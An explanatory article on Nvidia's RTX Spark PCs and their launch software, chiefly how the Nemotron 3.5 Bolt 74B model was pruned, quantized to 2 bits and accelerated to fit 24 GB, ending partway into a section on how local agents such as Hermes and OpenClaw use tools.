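# Nvidia's launch software for RTX Spark PCs: local AI agents, Adobe applications and game characters

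## What RTX Spark is and what Nvidia announced on 13 October 2026

RTX Spark is Nvidia's chip and platform for Windows laptops and small desktop computers. It combines a general-purpose processor and a graphics processor in one package, and the two share a single large memory. Graphics processors, the chips Nvidia became known for, draw the pictures in games and now do much of the arithmetic in AI data centres. The shared memory has room for fairly large AI models, which the owner can run on the PC itself instead of sending each request to a company's servers. Models run this way are called local models. The first RTX Spark laptops went on sale on 16 October 2026.

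Three days earlier Nvidia announced the software that would come with them. The main announcement was Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a pair of language models (programs that read and write text). Nvidia built the larger model for agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use other software to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might open a folder of receipts, read each one and fill in a spreadsheet. The smaller model is for conversation, including with a game's non-player characters (NPCs), the computer-controlled shopkeepers and guards who normally recite prewritten lines. Nvidia also announced tools for developers, new functions in creative programs, including Adobe's, and a test of the smaller model in the role-playing game Skyrim.

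### The machine

Bertonzin (2026), in *NVIDIA lança RTX Spark com GPU Blackwell*, describes the chip as two silicon tiles joined by a fast connection called NVLink C2C. One tile is the graphics processor, and the other holds the main processor, the memory controller and the input and output circuits. The graphics processor uses Nvidia's Blackwell architecture, as do the company's RTX 50 cards for gaming PCs. The main processor is a Grace, which Nvidia developed with the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, according to Ars Technica's *Nvidia RTX Spark comes to Windows PCs* (2026). Reviewers often call the chip by its own name, N1X.

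Nvidia's product page leads with four figures, each given as "up to": 6,144 graphics cores, 20 processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one petaflop of AI performance. Zac Bowden tested the top version for a week before the launch, and his Windows Central article, *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week*, lists 18 or 20 processor cores and 5,120 or 6,144 graphics cores. The smaller graphics processor has a sixth fewer cores than the advertised maximum.

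A petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's figure is for 4-bit precision (FP4), where each number can have only sixteen values. Arithmetic on longer numbers is slower, so a program that needs 8 or 16 bits runs at well below a petaflop. Nvidia's figure is also a peak, which real programs seldom reach.

The more unusual part is the unified memory, a single pool that both processors use directly. In an ordinary gaming PC, the graphics card has its own memory, and a model too big for it has to spill over into main memory, which the card can reach only through a much slower connection. In RTX Spark, the graphics processor can work on anything that fits in the pool. HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Spark PCs Packing 1 Petaflop Of Local AI* reports a demonstration in which a detailed city, built with the Unreal game engine, loaded entirely into this memory, which the site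 considered impossible on today's separate graphics cards. Windows and every open program also use this pool, so a model can never use all 128 GB.

When pre-orders opened on 7 October, Roach (2026), in *Pre-orders are live on Nvidia RTX Spark devices*, listed the cheapest machines at $2,599. GamesRadar+'s *The cheapest Nvidia RTX Spark gaming laptops are $2,599.99* gives nearly the same price. A laptop at that price is unlikely to have the 128 GB of memory found in the best-equipped model. Just before the launch, Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, praised the platform's graphics and AI performance as the best in its class, but criticised its price premium and its low scores in tests that use a single processor core. Bowden describes the first machines as high-end products for developers and people who make video, images and 3D work, and thinks Nvidia wants them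 to compete with Apple's MacBook Pro.

### Windows on Arm

Most Windows PCs have an Intel or AMD processor, and most Windows programs are built for that type of processor, known as x86. Grace is an Arm processor, related to the chips in phones, and uses a different set of instructions, so it cannot run x86 programs directly. Windows on Arm, the version of Windows on these machines, translates a program's instructions while it runs, which is called emulation. The user usually notices only some loss of speed. To avoid that loss, the software's maker has to rebuild the program for Arm as a native version.

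Translation slows some programs more than others. Walker (2026) of Nvidia reports in *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* that the native version of Adobe Illustrator performs up to 30% better than the emulated one. Emulation therefore reduced Illustrator's speed by at most a little under a quarter in Nvidia's comparisons. Only code for the main processor needs translating, so a program that leaves most of its work to the graphics processor should slow down less.

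Translation does not work for programs that run deep inside Windows, such as drivers, so their makers must supply Arm versions. Several multiplayer games depend on anti-cheat software of this kind, which helps explain why Chiappetta lists some incompatibility with anti-cheat systems as a weakness of RTX Spark.

Many of the tools that AI developers normally use did not exist for Windows on Arm. For the launch, Nvidia and Microsoft supplied the first Windows-on-Arm build of PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks, that works with CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its graphics processors. CoRRiENTE's *NVIDIA「RTX Spark」搭載ノートPCがASUS・Dell・HP・Lenovo・Microsoft・MSIから発売* (2026) adds that 97% of the 15,000 most popular packages for the programming language Python now have support, which leaves about 450 without it. One way around this is the Windows Subsystem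 for Linux, which runs Linux tools inside Windows. At the start of December, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* (Delgado, 2026) also announced experimental support for two versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Omarchy, on RTX Spark laptops.

### What a local model needs from the machine

A language model handles text in tokens, units that are often a part of a word. It writes one token at a time, and for each it runs a long calculation with its parameters, also called weights: the stored numbers that training has fixed and that make up the model. The larger models for home use have tens of billions of them. All of them should be in memory while the model runs, and the space they need follows from simple arithmetic:

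memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

In its press release of 1 June, Nvidia (2026) advertised that RTX Spark could run models with 120 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for publishing models, such a model takes 240 GB of memory, nearly twice the 128 GB in the best-equipped RTX Spark machine. At 8 bits it takes 120 GB, which leaves 8 GB for Windows and other software. At 4 bits it takes 60 GB and fits comfortably. Nvidia's claim is therefore realistic only for a model whose parameters have been reduced to a lower precision.

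The shrinking is called quantization. It rounds each parameter so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually does little harm. At lower bit counts, the rounding is coarser and the model tends to make more mistakes, unless its developers train it to handle the lost precision. Nvidia says it did this with the larger Bolt model, which it reduced to 2 bits.

Besides its weights, the model keeps in memory intermediate results for the tokens it has already read and written, and these take up more space as the conversation or document gets longer. The same press release mentions contexts of up to a million tokens, the length of several long novels. Depending on the model's design, a context that long can take up many gigabytes in addition to the weights.

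Memory size decides whether a model fits. How fast it writes depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that the processor can fetch from memory each second. To produce one token, the graphics processor has to fetch every parameter that takes part in the calculation, and then fetch them all again for the next token. The arithmetic itself takes less time than the fetching, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. This gives an upper limit:

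tokens per second = bandwidth in GB per second ÷ GB fetched per token

A model of 120 billion parameters at 4 bits each occupies 60 GB. A hypothetical computer that can fetch 240 GB per second could therefore write at most four tokens per second with it, or about three English words. That is tolerable for a short answer but painfully slow for an agent that has to write several pages to finish a task. Writing faster would require a smaller model, or one that uses fewer of its parameters at a time, rather than a higher petaflop rating.

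Mixture of experts is a way of doing the second. A model of this design keeps all its parameters in memory, but the processor fetches and uses only some of them for each token. The larger Bolt model has 74 billion parameters and uses 9 billion per token. At 4 bits each, those 9 billion take up 4.5 GB, and the limit on the same imaginary computer rises to 53 tokens per second. This design suits RTX Spark, which has a lot of fairly slow memory. It uses LPDDR5x, the type found in thin laptops, which moves data more slowly than the memory on a powerful graphics card. The four figures at the top of Nvidia's product page don't include bandwidth, although for this purpose it would be more useful to a buyer than the petaflop figure.

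The petaflop rating matters at an earlier stage, when the model processes the user's request before generating an answer. It can process many tokens of the request together, using each parameter it fetches many times, so arithmetic limits the speed of this stage. A high rating shortens the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and seeing the start of the answer. Agents process a lot of text, including files, web pages and the output of other programs, so a short delay can matter as much for their work as fast generation.

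### From the unveiling to the shops

Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark on 1 June 2026 in Taipei, during the Computex trade fair. Microsoft's *Introducing a powerful new chapter for Windows PCs* (2026) is dated 31 May because it was still the previous day in the United States. Software was part of the plan from the beginning. Nvidia said in June that Adobe was rebuilding Photoshop and Premiere for the chip, and in a blog post from the same event it promised a Windows version of OpenShell, a program for running agents under restrictions. Laptops and desktops were to follow in the autumn, but no one had yet disclosed prices.

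In early September, around the IFA electronics fair in Berlin, the launch window narrowed to October. Windows Central's *NVIDIA confirms RTX Spark configurations and availability* reported at the time that the chip would come in two versions. Pre-orders began on 7 October, and Nvidia briefed journalists in San Francisco on the 8th. Nvidia announced the software on the 13th, and the first independent test results came out on the 15th. ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI began selling laptops on the 16th.

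Nvidia has since added to the package. On 28 October, *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) presented a speech transcription model and a setting that divides the graphics processor's time between the program on screen and an agent in the background. Compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI went on sale on 18 November, all with the full 20 processor cores and 6,144 graphics cores. Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft had not yet released theirs.

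### The announcement of 13 October

Nvidia argues for local AI on the grounds of privacy and cost. Walker writes that files and code processed by a local model stay on the PC, and that the owner avoids the per-token charges that customers of cloud models often pay. Multiplayer.it's *Dai super NPC di Skyrim ai nuovi tool Adobe*, published on the day of the announcement, also lists less dependence on cloud services as an aim.

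The argument is sound for work that stays on the PC, but not all of it will. Walker also describes Switchyard, an Nvidia program that gives everyday tasks to a local model and sends harder reasoning to models in the cloud. The usual charges apply to that cloud work, and the data leaves the PC. The saving on tokens also requires spending at least $2,599 first, so it matters most to people who would otherwise run up large bills.

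The table lists what Nvidia announced. Information on the larger Bolt model comes from Multiplayer.it, and most of the rest comes from Rezende (2026), *NVIDIA Reforça Ecossistema RTX Spark com IA Local e Integração em SkyrimNET*, with details from CoRRiENTE's account of the launch. A dash means these reports give no date for the item.

| Item | What Nvidia promised | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B | Open model for agents, small enough for 24 GB of memory | 15 October |
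| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 4 GB model for conversation and interactive characters | Skyrim test from 23 October |
| SkyrimNET | Test of Bolt E4B in a Skyrim mod that gives NPCs memory, a voice and unscripted dialogue | From 23 October |
| Agent programs | Guided installation of Hermes, OpenClaw and others, with controls on what an agent may do | Laptop launch, 16 October |
| PAIR | End of the beta phase for a tool that lets other computers at home use the RTX Spark machine's models | – |
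| Llama Windows | Program from the company Hugging Face that runs local models from the Windows system tray | – |
| Broadcast 2.3 | Effects for recorded video, new voice profiles, control by agents | – |
| ComfyUI | Smoother motion and high dynamic range for video in this image and video generator | – |
| Adobe programs | Native Photoshop and Premiere in beta; Substance 3D later | Laptop launch; "soon" for Substance 3D |

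This can only loosely be called day-one software, because Nvidia set the release of the larger Bolt model for a day before the laptops and the Skyrim test for a week after them. The native versions of Photoshop and Premiere arrived with the laptops, but as betas. *Adobe rebuilt Photoshop and Premiere for NVIDIA's RTX Spark platform* (Moon, 2026), published the day before the laptops arrived, had described them as rebuilt for the new chip.

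## Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B: fitting an agent model into 24 GB

Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B, the larger Bolt model, accepts text, images and video and can write tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software perform an action. Its full name, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB, refers to its 74 billion parameters, the 9 billion active for each token, and the 24 GB of memory it runs in.

Nvidia released Bolt's weights on 15 October together with a bigger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) presents Super VL as a model that companies can adapt and run on their own servers. Bolt is a cut-down version of Super VL, and the technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (Nvidia, 2026) describes how Nvidia reduced its size.

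Super VL has 120 billion parameters, which take 60 GB at 4 bits each. To fit the model into 24 GB, Nvidia removed 46 billion parameters and then stored most of the rest in about 2 bits each. It needed both steps because the remaining 74 billion parameters would still take 37 GB at 4 bits each, and the full 120 billion would take about 34 GB if they were stored the way Bolt's are.

### The parent model

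Super VL is itself a reworked version of an older model, Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia first trained the model on a trillion tokens to match the predictions of a larger one, Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In this technique, called distillation, the small model (the student) learns from the probabilities that the large model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone.

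Nvidia then extended the context to a million tokens and added 65 billion tokens of software-engineering material, including whole code repositories, build logs and records of agents at work. In a controlled comparison, the added material raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 48.4% to 61.8% with the agent program Codex. It also damaged the model's handling of very long texts. The score on a million-token test dropped to 33.5, and Nvidia trained the model on another 9 billion tokens to bring it back up to 81.0. The last stages added vision and used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

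NVIDIA's release post, *Open From Data Center to Desktop*, says Super VL is five times faster than the next best open agent model in its class. NVIDIA's engineers measured a smaller lead on a data-centre chip, with 2.34 times the throughput of Qwen3.5 122B and 1.90 times that of Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, both from the Chinese company Alibaba. The five-fold figure comes from a public ranking with different test conditions, and neither result is a good guide to speed on a laptop.

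### Why a long context stays cheap

Bolt passes each token through 88 layers. Forty are mixture-of-experts layers, forty are Mamba-2 layers, and eight are attention layers. Super VL has the same 88 layers.

An attention layer relates the current token to all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, the program running the model stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. This store, the KV cache, grows as the text gets longer. A Mamba-2 layer instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which it updates with each token, so it needs as much memory after ten tokens as after 100,000. A summary of fixed size loses detail, so designers usually keep a few attention layers for looking up exact words and numbers.

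Bartlett (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on One RTX 3090*, worked out what this saves. Each of the eight attention layers has two sets of keys and values, called heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number:

8 layers × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 8,192 bytes per token

Bolt's longest context is 131,072 tokens (128K), so a full cache takes 1.07 GB. The software on Bartlett's machine reported exactly that amount. If all 88 layers were attention layers of this type, the cache would take 11.8 GB, half of Bolt's memory budget. The Mamba-2 layers took 0.17 GB whether he set the context to 32K or 128K.

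The mixture-of-experts layers store nothing about earlier tokens, but they contain over 90% of the parameters. Each layer has several hundred small networks called experts. A selector scores them for every token, and only the nine highest-scoring experts run, along with one shared expert that processes every token. Since the next token may use a different nine, all the experts have to stay in memory.

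### Cutting 120 billion parameters to 74 billion

Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and adapting models, offers its own copies of Bolt. Its download page, *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, links to a single research paper, *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which explains how the 46 billion parameters were removed. The paper describes a method for shrinking a finished model without training a new one from scratch.

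Nvidia first ranked the experts by running 8 million tokens through Super VL and scoring each expert's contribution to the output of its layer. The score is the weight the selector gave the expert multiplied by the size of the expert's output, averaged over the tokens that expert handled. An expert that the selector picks often but that hardly changes the layer's output gets a low score. Nvidia similarly ranked the channels inside the experts, which are the rows and columns of numbers that set each expert's width.

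The engineers then had to decide how many experts to keep in each of the 40 layers, and how wide to make them. There are far too many combinations to try one by one, so they made the choice part of the training. During the search, each layer ran as a blend of its possible sizes, and a small auxiliary network controlled the proportions. Training adjusted the proportions to lower a sum of two penalties:

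total loss = distillation loss + budget loss

The distillation loss measures how much the shrunken model's predictions differ from those of Super VL, and it rises when too much is cut. The budget loss is zero when the parameter count P is within 5% of the target b and |P/b − 1| otherwise, so cutting too little raises it.

The search settled within 8 billion tokens. Super VL has 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and Bolt has between 240 and 496. Bolt's experts are narrower, by an amount that also varies by layer. Nvidia decided before the search to run 9 experts per token instead of 22. It left the Mamba-2 layers, attention layers and shared experts at full size.

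After the search, distillation continued for another 112 billion tokens, the last 48 billion of them with 128K contexts. The whole job used 128 graphics processors for about 64 hours, or roughly 8,200 processor-hours, which is little computing time for a model of this size. Super VL's training used about 26 trillion tokens, more than 200 times as many.

Bolt uses only part of the method in *Star Elastic*, whose main appeal is that one training run produces several models, each nested inside the next. *Star Elastic* describes models with 23 and 12 billion parameters derived from one with 30 billion. For Bolt, Nvidia set a single target size and produced one model. The low-precision versions in *Star Elastic* went no lower than 4 bits, so the paper provides no evidence that 2 bits would work.

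Before any quantization, the shrunken model averaged 54.74 on nine benchmarks, about 5% below Super VL's 57.58. The search had dealt only with the language part, so Nvidia's engineers then reattached Super VL's image-reading component and retrained the connection on about 6.6 million image samples. They also trained the model with reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which raised its score from 48 to 56 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a model has to complete tasks using other software. Further training improved the partial marks for individual tasks but did not increase the number of tasks that passed.

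### Two bits per weight

At 16 bits each, Bolt's 74 billion parameters take 148 GB. They would take 19 GB in IQ2_XXS, a storage format that uses 2.0625 bits per parameter. The format is part of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home.

Plain 2-bit storage would allow each weight only four values. IQ2_XXS allows more values in about the same space by encoding weights in groups of eight. For each group, 8 bits select one of 256 preset patterns of sizes, and 7 bits record which weights are negative (the eighth sign follows from the other seven). Four groups share a 4-bit scale, a number that multiplies the sizes in their patterns. The total is 64 bits for 32 weights, or 2 bits each. The model card *IQ2 NL IQ3 NL Test Models* notes that formats of this family work on blocks of 256 weights. Each block also has a 16-bit scale, which adds the remaining 0.0625 bits per weight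 (16 divided by 256).

If Nvidia had simply rounded the finished weights this coarsely, the model would have lost a lot of its accuracy. It used quantization-aware distillation instead, so that the model could adapt to the rounding during training. Methods of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The training program rounds a copy of the weights to the 2-bit format.
2. It runs the same text through the rounded model and the 16-bit original, which acts as the teacher.
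3. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token, and calculates how each weight should change to bring them closer.
4. It applies these changes to a high-precision copy of the weights, then rounds again and repeats.

A single correction is far too small to move a weight from one 2-bit value to another, so the high-precision copy accumulates corrections until enough of them in the same direction add up to move it.

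To compare the probabilities, Nvidia found that a measure called Jaccard loss worked best. For every possible next token, the program takes the smaller of the two probabilities and the larger of the two, and adds each set up:

loss = 1 − (sum of the smaller probabilities ÷ sum of the larger probabilities)

Suppose the 16-bit model gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 20% and "fox" 10%, while the rounded one gives 50%, 40% and 10%. The smaller percentages for each word add up to 80 and the larger ones to 120, so the loss is 1 − 80/120, or one third. Identical predictions would give a loss of zero.

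Training at 2 bits was more sensitive to the choice of training text than training at 4 bits. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, was also twice as high. The main stage ran for 26 billion tokens, and scores were still rising between 10 and 26 billion. A second stage of 10 million tokens used a newer teacher that needed fewer tokens to finish a task.

Nvidia openly calls the compression "lossy by design". It argues that for a fixed amount of memory, a large model at 2 bits is more accurate than a smaller one at 4. Its tests on Bolt support this, but they aren't independent, since Nvidia also chose the design.

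### Where the 24 GB goes

Nvidia applied the 2-bit format only to the experts. The other parts are small enough that keeping them at higher precision takes little extra memory. The sizes and precisions in the table come from *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*. The last column is calculated from them and is relevant to speed.

| Part of the model | Bits per weight | Size (GB) | Fetched per token (GB) |
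|---|---|---|---|
| Selectable experts | 2.0625 | 17.05 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Shared experts | 2.0625 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mamba-2 layers | 4.5 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Attention layers | 8.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Connections into and out of the experts | 8.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Input table (tokens to numbers) | 8.5 | 0.57 | almost 0 |
| Output layer (numbers to tokens) | 8.5 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Expert selectors and small Mamba-2 parts | 32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
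| **Total** | | **22.01** | **4.7–5.0** |

Caches and working space for a 128K context add 0.87 GB, and a helper model that speeds up text generation adds 0.96 GB, bringing the total to 23.83 GB, 0.17 GB under the target. This excludes the image-reading component, which takes another 1.68 GB, so the "24GB" in the name applies only to text. An agent that reads screenshots needs about 25.5 GB in total.

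Unsloth's guide to running the model, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, lists Nvidia's download at 23.6 GB, but Bartlett gives 22.02 GB. The two figures probably describe versions of the file that store the input table at different precisions. According to Unsloth, Nvidia's file stores the table at 32 bits per weight, which takes 2.15 GB. At the 8.5 bits given in Nvidia's technical report, it takes 0.57 GB. Bartlett's graphics card held 21.44 GB of weights, which apparently didn't include the table. Adding the smaller table gives 22.01 GB, and adding the larger one gives 23.59 GB. A difference in units fits slightly less well, since 23.6 GB equals 21.98 GB in programs that count a gigabyte as 1.074 billion bytes instead of a billion. Neither explanation accounts for the size of Unsloth's own copy, which has the smaller table and should come to about 22 GB, but which the guide lists at 23.1 GB.

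Bartlett tested whether the model runs in 24 GB. He used an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020 with 24 GB of its own memory (24 binary gigabytes, or 25.8 billion bytes), and set the context to the full 128K. The model ran with 2,310 MiB to spare, about 2.4 GB. His set-up left out the helper model and the image component, which take 2.64 GB together, so the two would not have fitted together alongside his 16-bit cache. Bartlett points out that Nvidia's recommended settings start with cards of 32 GB or more and use half the maximum context.

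Unsloth also recommends 32 GB, and 48 to 64 GB for more headroom. The RTX 3090 test is consistent with this because a model can use nearly all the memory on a separate graphics card. In a shared pool of 32 GB, Bolt would leave about 8 GB for Windows, a browser and the agent program, which is tight. For smaller machines, Unsloth made a version that stores some of the experts at about 1 bit per weight. It takes 20.7 GB, only 3 GB less, and the extra rounding will probably reduce accuracy.

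### How fast it can write

A local model's maximum speed is memory bandwidth divided by the gigabytes it must fetch per token. Bolt fetches around 4.8 GB per token. As the table shows, the experts make up four fifths of the file, but only a few of them run for each token. Most of the data fetched is for the Mamba-2 layers and other parts that run every time, which Nvidia stored at higher precision. Multiplying Bolt's 9 billion active parameters by 2.0625 bits gives 2.3 GB, which is too low because it ignores that higher precision.

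The 2-bit format therefore reduces memory use much more than it increases speed. With the experts at 4.5 bits, the model would be far too large for 24 GB, but each token would require fetching only about a fifth more data.

The RTX 3090 can read 936 GB per second from memory, which limits it to 195 tokens per second. Bartlett measured about 90. The gap is not surprising, because the formula leaves out the arithmetic, the unpacking of the 2-bit weights and the pauses between steps. With 102,400 tokens already in the context, his speed fell only from 91 to 82 tokens per second. A small drop is expected, since only eight layers attend to earlier tokens. Halving the precision of the KV cache, a common way to save memory, freed about 0.5 GB but cut the speed at that context length to 61 tokens per second.

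Bolt's maximum speed on RTX Spark is harder to calculate. Digital Applied (2026) warns that the 600 GB per second quoted in many articles about the platform is not its memory bandwidth. On the imaginary computer used earlier, which fetches 240 GB per second, Bolt could generate at most 50 tokens per second. Nvidia reports 84 tokens per second on a real RTX Spark laptop with speculative decoding.

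### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding pairs the main model with a much smaller one, the drafter. As *From Chains to Trees* (2026) describes it, the drafter proposes a run of tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The program keeps the tokens before the first one the main model rejects, discards the rest, and adds one token from the main model.

If the text so far is "She flew from New", the drafter might propose "York to London on Monday". The main model would also have produced "York to London", but followed by "last" instead of "on". One pass of the main model therefore adds four words, "York to London last", which would otherwise take four passes. A bad drafter wastes time but can't lower the quality of the text, because only words the main model would have produced are kept.

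The fastest drafters propose all their tokens at once, which can produce words that don't fit together. If the next words could be "San Diego" or "Los Angeles", a drafter that fills each position separately may produce "San Angeles". *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, addresses this problem. A DSpark drafter first calculates probabilities for every position at once. A second, very small component then goes through the positions from left to right and adjusts each choice to suit the token before it. After "San", it makes "Diego" more likely and "Angeles" less likely. DSpark also estimates how likely the main model is to accept each token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes using this estimate to decide how many drafted tokens to check when a server is busy.

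DSpark is the default drafter for Bolt in Unsloth's software, where it takes 833 MB. The drafter that Nvidia released with Bolt uses a different design, LiLiCorr. It keeps the eight most likely tokens for each of seven positions and scores in a single step how well all the neighbouring candidates go together. It then picks the final sequence just by looking up these scores, without the left-to-right calculation that DSpark uses. On recorded agent tasks, Nvidia estimates that Bolt advances 4.18 tokens per pass with LiLiCorr and 3.68 with DSpark. *LiLiCorr* (2026), the paper that introduced the design, reported a smaller gap with the model Qwen3-8B, which averaged 5.16 tokens per pass with LiLiCorr and 5.08 with DSpark, and wrote about 6% faster with LiLiCorr. Unsloth users probably lose some speed by using DSpark, the older design, but Nvidia recommends it for Bolt's smaller sister model,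 Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on the DGX Spark desktop computer.

Producing four tokens per pass makes the model less than four times faster. Nvidia's report treats checking a whole draft as adding almost no time, which is optimistic for a mixture of experts. Each of the eight tokens in a pass may need its own nine experts, up to 72 in a layer, so a pass can require fetching almost 8 GB, compared with 4.8 GB for a single token. The drafter adds up to another gigabyte. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026) gives figures for Lightning, which is also a mixture of experts. DSpark raised its speed from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens per second (1.7 times) on short programming problems, and from 73.3 to 108.5 (1.5 times) on a more mixed test.

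### Nvidia's speed test on RTX Spark

Only Nvidia appears to have published speeds for Bolt on RTX Spark. Its engineers used a Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra with 128 GB of memory, running Windows 11 and llama.cpp. One test measured writing speed on programming prompts, and the other timed a replay of recorded agent sessions. The competing models ran at about 4 bits, each with its own drafting method. Gemma is Google's family of open models.

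| Model | Tokens per second (programming) | Replay of agent sessions (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt 74B, 2-bit | 84.0 | 601 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 96.6 | 454 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100.6 | 481 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.3 | 1,043 |

Bolt generates text almost as fast as Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, but on the agent sessions, which are closer to its intended use, it took 32% longer than Qwen3.6. Qwen3.8 27B is much slower because it isn't a mixture of experts and uses all its parameters for every token.

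Drafters also work best on code, because it is predictable. In Nvidia's tests at the usual settings, Bolt advanced 5.2 tokens per pass on code and 3.4 on creative writing. If each pass takes equally long, 84 tokens per second for code corresponds to about 55 for creative writing. That is still several times faster than people read, so the difference will mostly affect agents that write long plans and reports.

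### What the compression cost

The scores below are Nvidia's. They cover Super VL, Bolt before and after the reduction to 2 bits, and two competitors that could run on the same machine.

| Benchmark | Super VL | Bolt, 16-bit | Bolt, 2-bit | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work) | 34.5 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 37.2 |
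| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 48.7 | 26.3 |
| WebArena (using websites) | 57.4 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 36.6 | 38.2 |
| MCP-Atlas (using other software) | 51.2 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 51.2 | – |
| PinchBench (agent tasks) | 90.3 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 74.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 79.6 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 22.2 |

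Reducing the parameters from 16 bits to 2 shrank the model from 148 GB to 22 GB and lowered its scores by about three points on most of these tests. The exception is factual recall, where Bolt answers a third fewer questions correctly than Super VL, and fewer than either of the smaller competitors. Unlike procedures, facts seem to depend on having many precise parameters. An agent that can search the web or read the user's files can work around this, but Bolt is a poor choice for answering general-knowledge questions offline. The reduction to 2 bits did make Bolt more likely to decline to answer instead of inventing something, and its score on the part of the same benchmark that rewards this rose from 56.1 to 61.3.

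Nvidia put Bolt at a disadvantage by testing the competitors' accuracy at 16 bits, at which Qwen3.6 would need 70 GB. The competitors may do slightly worse at the 4 bits people would use in practice. Two other choices help Bolt. Qwen's developers report a score of 62.8 for their model on MCP-Atlas, ten points above Bolt's, but Nvidia could not reproduce that score and used its own result of 51.2. The accuracy table in the technical report also leaves out Qwen3.8 27B, the slow model from the speed test. Nvidia writes in its post that Bolt is "much faster than the smartest models" of similar size, which implies that some of them are more capable.

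The post also calls Bolt the number one open model in its class on PinchBench. In Nvidia's table, the 2-bit version scores 87.8, below Qwen3.6 at 88.1. The claim holds for the 16-bit version, which does not fit in 24 GB or even in the 128 GB of the largest RTX Spark machine. The claim might also hold for the 2-bit version against a 4-bit Qwen3.6, but the table doesn't include a score for that model.

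There is little independent evidence of Bolt's quality. Bartlett tested whether Bolt correctly sorted 47 requests from his own agent program, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It tied with the model he compared it with. A test that small could only reveal a large difference, and it didn't include the long tasks Nvidia designed Bolt for.

### How open it is

Anyone can download the LiLiCorr drafter and Bolt's weights, in both the original 16-bit version and the 2-bit version. The files work with llama.cpp, Ollama, LM Studio and other common programs. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, all Nemotron 3.5 models come under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive AI-model licence that allows commercial use and modification. Older models such as Nemotron 3 Super remain under an Nvidia licence.

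Nvidia has released more material for Super VL than for Bolt. For Super VL it published the base model from before the final training stages, datasets for both early and late training, and training recipes. Its main code repository has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence. For Bolt, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* lists only weights for download, though it does give detailed settings for each compression step, including learning rates and token counts. The text for those steps came largely from the data used to train Super VL and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Some of the later training used text generated by other companies' models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

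Another laboratory could therefore repeat the method and would probably get a similar model, but it would need Nvidia's data mixture, including the practice runs from reinforcement learning, to rebuild Bolt exactly. "Open weights" describes the release accurately. "Open source", in the stricter sense of releasing everything needed to rebuild the model, fits Super VL better than Bolt.

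## Running personal agents on the PC: Hermes, OpenClaw and the OpenShell sandbox

A model such as Bolt needs an agent program to carry out its tool calls, and on RTX Spark the owner chooses that program. Nvidia's announcement of 13 October, which a Windows forum reposted as *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*, lists six: GitHub Copilot, Hermes, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Pi and WorkBuddy. Copilot and Pi are for writing software. Hermes and OpenClaw are general assistants that work with the owner's files, messages and programs.

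### How an agent sorts eight emails

At the launch event in Seoul on 16 October, a presenter asked an agent to sort eight emails by importance, and it divided them into four levels. It then went through the user's Google Calendar and Drive and put together an overview of current work, as 권 (2026), in *엔비디아, 346만원부터 'RTX 스파크' 출시*, reported for the Korean news site inews24. Agents of this kind all work in much the same way. For the emails, the steps would be roughly these:

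1. The program sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs. A tool for reading mail might need the name of a folder and a number of messages.
2. The model returns a tool call with the name of the mail tool, the folder "inbox" and the number eight.
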